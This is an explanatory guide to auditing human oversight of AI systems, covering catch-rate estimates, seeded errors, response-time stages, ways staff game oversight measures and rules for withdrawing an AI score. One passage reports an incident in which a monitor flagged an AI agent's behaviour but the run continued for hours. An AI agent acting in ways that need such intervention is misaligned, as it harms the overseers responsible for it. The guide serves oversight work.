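An audit also lets a deployer estimate the hit rate on real cases. Suppose an auditor confirms that 15 of Paul's 20 overrides were right. She then rechecks 200 of the 980 scores he approved and finds one error, which suggests about five errors in all 980. Paul's estimated hit rate is 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 75%. But with only one error found, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to nearly 100%. The office needs to check a bigger sample or combine several officials' results before it draws any conclusion.

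The auditor should decide each case before she sees the AI's output or her colleague's decision, or she may repeat their mistakes. The sample should also include every kind of output. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* guidance describes a recruiting manager who had learned to review every candidate's score. The manager looked properly at the candidates the software marked green, but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. An auditor who checked only green candidates would have missed these careless rejections.

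*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also record whether people discover each defect during review, after review, or once the output is in use. A school could note whether a teacher, an auditor or a parent found each of the tutor's mistakes. If parents find more of them than teachers do, the teachers' checks are missing more mistakes than they catch.

### Other measures and how people game them

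A deployer can learn more from response times if it splits them into stages. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the review began, so faster alerts would have made little difference. In a school or shop, a delay at that stage could mean that the supervisor needed permission or couldn't find the right control.

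| Measure | How people can game it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | They open every alert at once to stop the clock and read it later, or they pause everything. | A late alert points to the tools, a late review to attention or workload, and a late stop to authority or the controls. |
| Whether the intervention fixed the problem | They close the case without checking, or avoid hard cases. | She lacked knowledge if she chose the wrong remedy. The tools are at fault if the right remedy had no effect. |
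| Response to escalations | Managers send automatic replies, or discourage staff from reporting. | Nobody with the authority to fix the problem has taken charge of it. |
| Errors in approved outputs | Someone picks easy cases for the audit, or a friendly auditor. | Obvious errors point to attention. Repeated errors of one kind point to knowledge. |
| Seeded errors | Staff share the answers, learn what fakes look like, or overrule everything. | It could be any of the four faults, so someone has to go through the misses. |

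Many of these tricks improve one measure but worsen another. A teacher who pauses every chat that raises an alert will have fast response times but a high false-alarm rate. Deployers should therefore look at the measures together and have someone other than the supervisor's manager choose the samples.

The quickest way to find out why a supervisor missed an error is to show it to her again, with no time pressure. If she still can't see it, she needs more knowledge or something to check the output against. If she sees it immediately, she was probably too busy or had stopped paying attention. She may say she noticed it at the time but didn't think she was allowed to act. If she tried to act and nothing happened, the tools need fixing.

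Dissanayake and colleagues traced their participants' checks in a similar way, using recordings and logs of what each person did.

| What happened in the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests. | 6 |
| The participant made only a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered. | 5 |
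| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it. | 4 |

In 28 of the 43 misses, the participant had run a check, but one that could not have exposed the defect. Telling participants to check more would probably have achieved little. They needed to know where the agent was likely to fail, which is what a vendor's behavior description is for. After participants saw their results halfway through the study, they fixed 51% of the planted defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but they recognized more of the defects. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

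### When to stop relying on the human check

A deployer should decide what counts as a poor result before it sees any results. It should also use the lower end of the interval for the catch rate to estimate how much protection supervisors provide. Suppose a benefits office's software produces 20 wrong scores in 1,000, and the office can accept six going uncorrected. If officials catch 75% of them, five get through. But if the office measured that rate with 40 seeded errors, the true rate could be 60%, which would let eight through, so the office can't yet claim that its officials make the system safe enough.

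These sample rules are for a fictional benefits office, which tests its staff with 40 seeded errors of each important kind every quarter. Another deployer might need different limits.

| Result | What the office does |
|---|---|
| An official misses a seeded error. | A colleague goes through it with her that day. There is no penalty. |
| Staff as a group catch fewer than 80% of one kind of error. | The manager goes through the misses, fixes the likeliest cause and repeats the test within a month. |
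| Staff overrule more than 5% of sound scores. | The manager checks whether the vendor's briefing is out of date, and asks for a second opinion on similar overrides. |
| The repeat test is also below 80%. | The office stops counting the human check as a safeguard against that error. Its risk assessment assumes that every such error reaches a claimant. |
| On that assumption, the system does more harm than the office can accept. | The office withdraws the score for the affected claims, and officials decide them without it. |
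| An override control fails, or a serious error gets through that no official could have caught. | The office suspends the score the same day. |
| The vendor says that it has fixed the problem. | The office tests staff on new seeded errors before it relies on them again. |

The repeat test makes staff less likely to fail through bad luck. An official who would catch 85% of such errors in the long run has about a 14% chance of scoring below 80% on one set of 40, but only about a 2% chance of doing so twice in a row.

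Officials can keep checking scores, since they will still catch some errors, but the office can no longer cite their checks as the reason the system is safe. It has to find other protection, for example by having the vendor block the error or by making it easier for claimants to appeal.

A withdrawal can be limited to part of a system's use. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital's clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. The ICO also suggests agreeing on how long the fallback will be used while developers fix the system.

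The office also needs to test the fallback by giving officials the same seeded claims without the score. If they would get 40 claims in 1,000 wrong, withdrawing a score that gets 20 wrong would leave claimants worse off, even if nobody catches any of the score's errors. The office should also compare the kinds of mistake, because 20 wrongly refused claims may do more harm than 40 small overpayments.
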